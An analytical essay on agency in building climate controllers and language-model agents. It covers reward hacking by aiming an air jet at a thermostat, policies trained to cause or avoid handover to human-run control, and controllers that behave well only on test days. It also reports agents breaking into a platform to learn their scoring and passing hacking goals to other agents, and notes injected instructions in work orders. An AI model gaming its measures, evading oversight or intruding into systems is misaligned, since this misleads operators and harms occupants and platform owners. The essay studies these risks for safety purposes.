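Recent definitions of an agent set different thresholds. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) excludes a robot that follows a predefined trajectory, because it doesn't generate its course of action at runtime in pursuit of a goal. That definition would also exclude a fixed schedule of vane positions, but it would include an MPC planner. A frozen policy is harder to classify, since it responds to each reading with a rule that training fixed in advance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale whose lowest level is purely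 reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal. A simple frozen policy might belong there, although Orseau and colleagues think it can be very natural to describe a purely reactive system as an agent.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) recounts an older, broader definition, the "weak notion" of agency that Wooldridge and Jennings proposed in 1995. It requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment, and initiative in pursuing goals. Most building controllers meet the requirement for timely responses, but few interact with other agents.

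### Bounded services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that even very capable AI need not take the form of general agents. Developers build systems to provide particular services, each with a limited task, limited resources and often limited time. Together, such services could do almost any job without any of them having broad, long-term goals. Drexler also argues that reinforcement learning doesn't by itself produce a reward-seeking agent, because reward guides training and is separate from the task the finished system performs.

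Most building controllers fit this description well. The hotel's valve controller, for example, sets one valve per unit and gives almost no weight to the next day. A narrow task doesn't prevent metric exploitation, but it limits the damage to what the equipment under the policy's control can do. A policy that controls only vanes and a valve could still aim cold air at a thermostat.

Critics doubt that AI will remain divided into narrow services. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which predates Drexler's report, that agents will outperform passive tools because agents can choose their own actions, data and computations. Richard Ngo argued in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) that some important jobs, such as running a company, provide too little data for task-by-task training, so developers will want systems that apply general skills to new tasks. Hubinger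 and colleagues warned that training on a bounded task might produce a policy that searches internally.

These objections are weaker for a valve controller than for a whole company, because a valve controller has plenty of data and little use for long plans. The objections would matter more if owners gave one system control of the valves, electricity purchases and sensor maintenance. Such a system could raise its score by changing which sensors get repaired, which a controller with access only to the valve can't do.

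### What depends on the answer

Moving the thermostat can change what a frozen policy's exploit does, so the building operator should repeat the audit after every change to the sensors. An MPC planner can adapt its exploit to the sensor's new position, so moving the sensor gives little protection unless the air jet can't reach it there.

The repairs also differ, because an installed frozen policy must be retrained after the developer corrects the reward, whereas a planner with a corrected score changes its behaviour at the next step. In either case, the developer could use the earlier jet formula to estimate the room's temperature and reward that estimate instead of the raw reading. If k, the jet's share of the air around the thermostat, is correctly set to 0.3, a reading of 24 °C gives an estimate of 27.4 °C, so aiming the jet no longer hides the discomfort. This resembles a proposal by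 Bill Hibbard, analysed by Everitt and colleagues in their paper on tampering, to base reward on a system's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. It works only if the estimate is accurate. If the formula assumes that k is always 0.1, the same reading gives 24.9 °C, and aiming the jet still increases the reward.

A reward specification can produce behaviour similar to resistance to correction, which is often associated with agents. Some plants return control to the old controller when a measured limit is broken for too long. Suppose a developer simulates this handover and stops counting reward when it happens. Most building rewards consist only of penalties, so training would favour an early handover, which ends the penalties. If every step instead earned a large bonus for staying in control, training would favour keeping the readings below the limit, even if that meant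 aiming an air jet at the sensor. Either policy could arise without any understanding of what a handover is.

Kenton and colleagues analysed a related model in which a person can override a system's decisions, and found that the best policy generally depends on how the override works. A developer can check for this dependence by training with different handover rules and comparing the policies. A frozen policy that never encountered a handover in training could not have learned to avoid or cause one.

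Concealment has a weak and a strong form. The jet is an example of the weak form. It conceals discomfort from anyone who relies on the thermostat's log, simply because the log and the reward use the same sensor. In the strong form, a controller behaves well when somebody is checking and differently at other times. This needs an input that distinguishes a check from ordinary operation, but not an intention to deceive. For example, the hotel system tests each new policy on recorded Sundays. If a policy could tell which day it was, repeated selection on those tests could favour one that did well on Sundays and badly during the week, which testing on other days would reveal.

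Passing a behavioural test may be weaker evidence that a system has the intended objective when the system is more capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong internal objective may still appear helpful because good behaviour serves that objective. The paper evaluates both what a model represents internally and what it does. For a small frozen valve policy, checking conditions at the desks and varying the test days is likely to be more useful than looking for a hidden goal.

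### Language-model agents

Unlike a frozen building policy, a language-model agent can take on new goals and information while it runs. Telling a frozen policy that somebody has moved the thermostat has no effect unless the policy has an input for that fact. A language-model agent can read the message, ask where the thermostat is now and change its plan without retraining. It can therefore meet Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent even when its weights are frozen.

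An AI agent can also look for information about its own score. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that the agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that hundreds of agents had adopted the goal of hacking the site after getting it from another AI agent, not a human. An ordinary valve policy cannot ask about its score or receive a new goal from another system. Both kinds of system are under pressure to score well, but a valve policy's gaming is little evidence of whether it would seek out its evaluators' methods.

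Language models have so far done little autonomous control of buildings. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026. They judged none ready for industry use, three close to it, and 63 suitable only for research. Twelve of the 15 studies mainly about control were done only in simulation. Many of the 66 used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the review is a better guide to what researchers have tested than to what current models could do.

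The main real-building evidence comes from the Office-in-the-Loop project, in which a language model set temperatures in an occupied office using sensor data, heat maps and occupants' feedback. When the model worked alone, it cut energy use by 47.9%. The trials covered about seven and a half weeks in two periods. Neubauer and colleagues class the project as human-in-the-loop, not autonomous control of safety-critical equipment.

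One system for controlling chillers took about two seconds per step, which is fast enough for decisions made every few minutes but too slow for control loops that run several times a second. The review also found that few designs check the source of the text a model receives. A work order or manual could therefore contain instructions that the model mistakes for legitimate ones. A valve policy with only numerical inputs does not have this vulnerability.

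Neubauer and colleagues consider an advisory role the most credible next step, in which the language model proposes settings and a physics-based model approves them. That check would need an accurate measure of conditions in the room. If it relied on the same thermostat as the score and did not account for the air jet, it could approve settings that blow cold air on the sensor.
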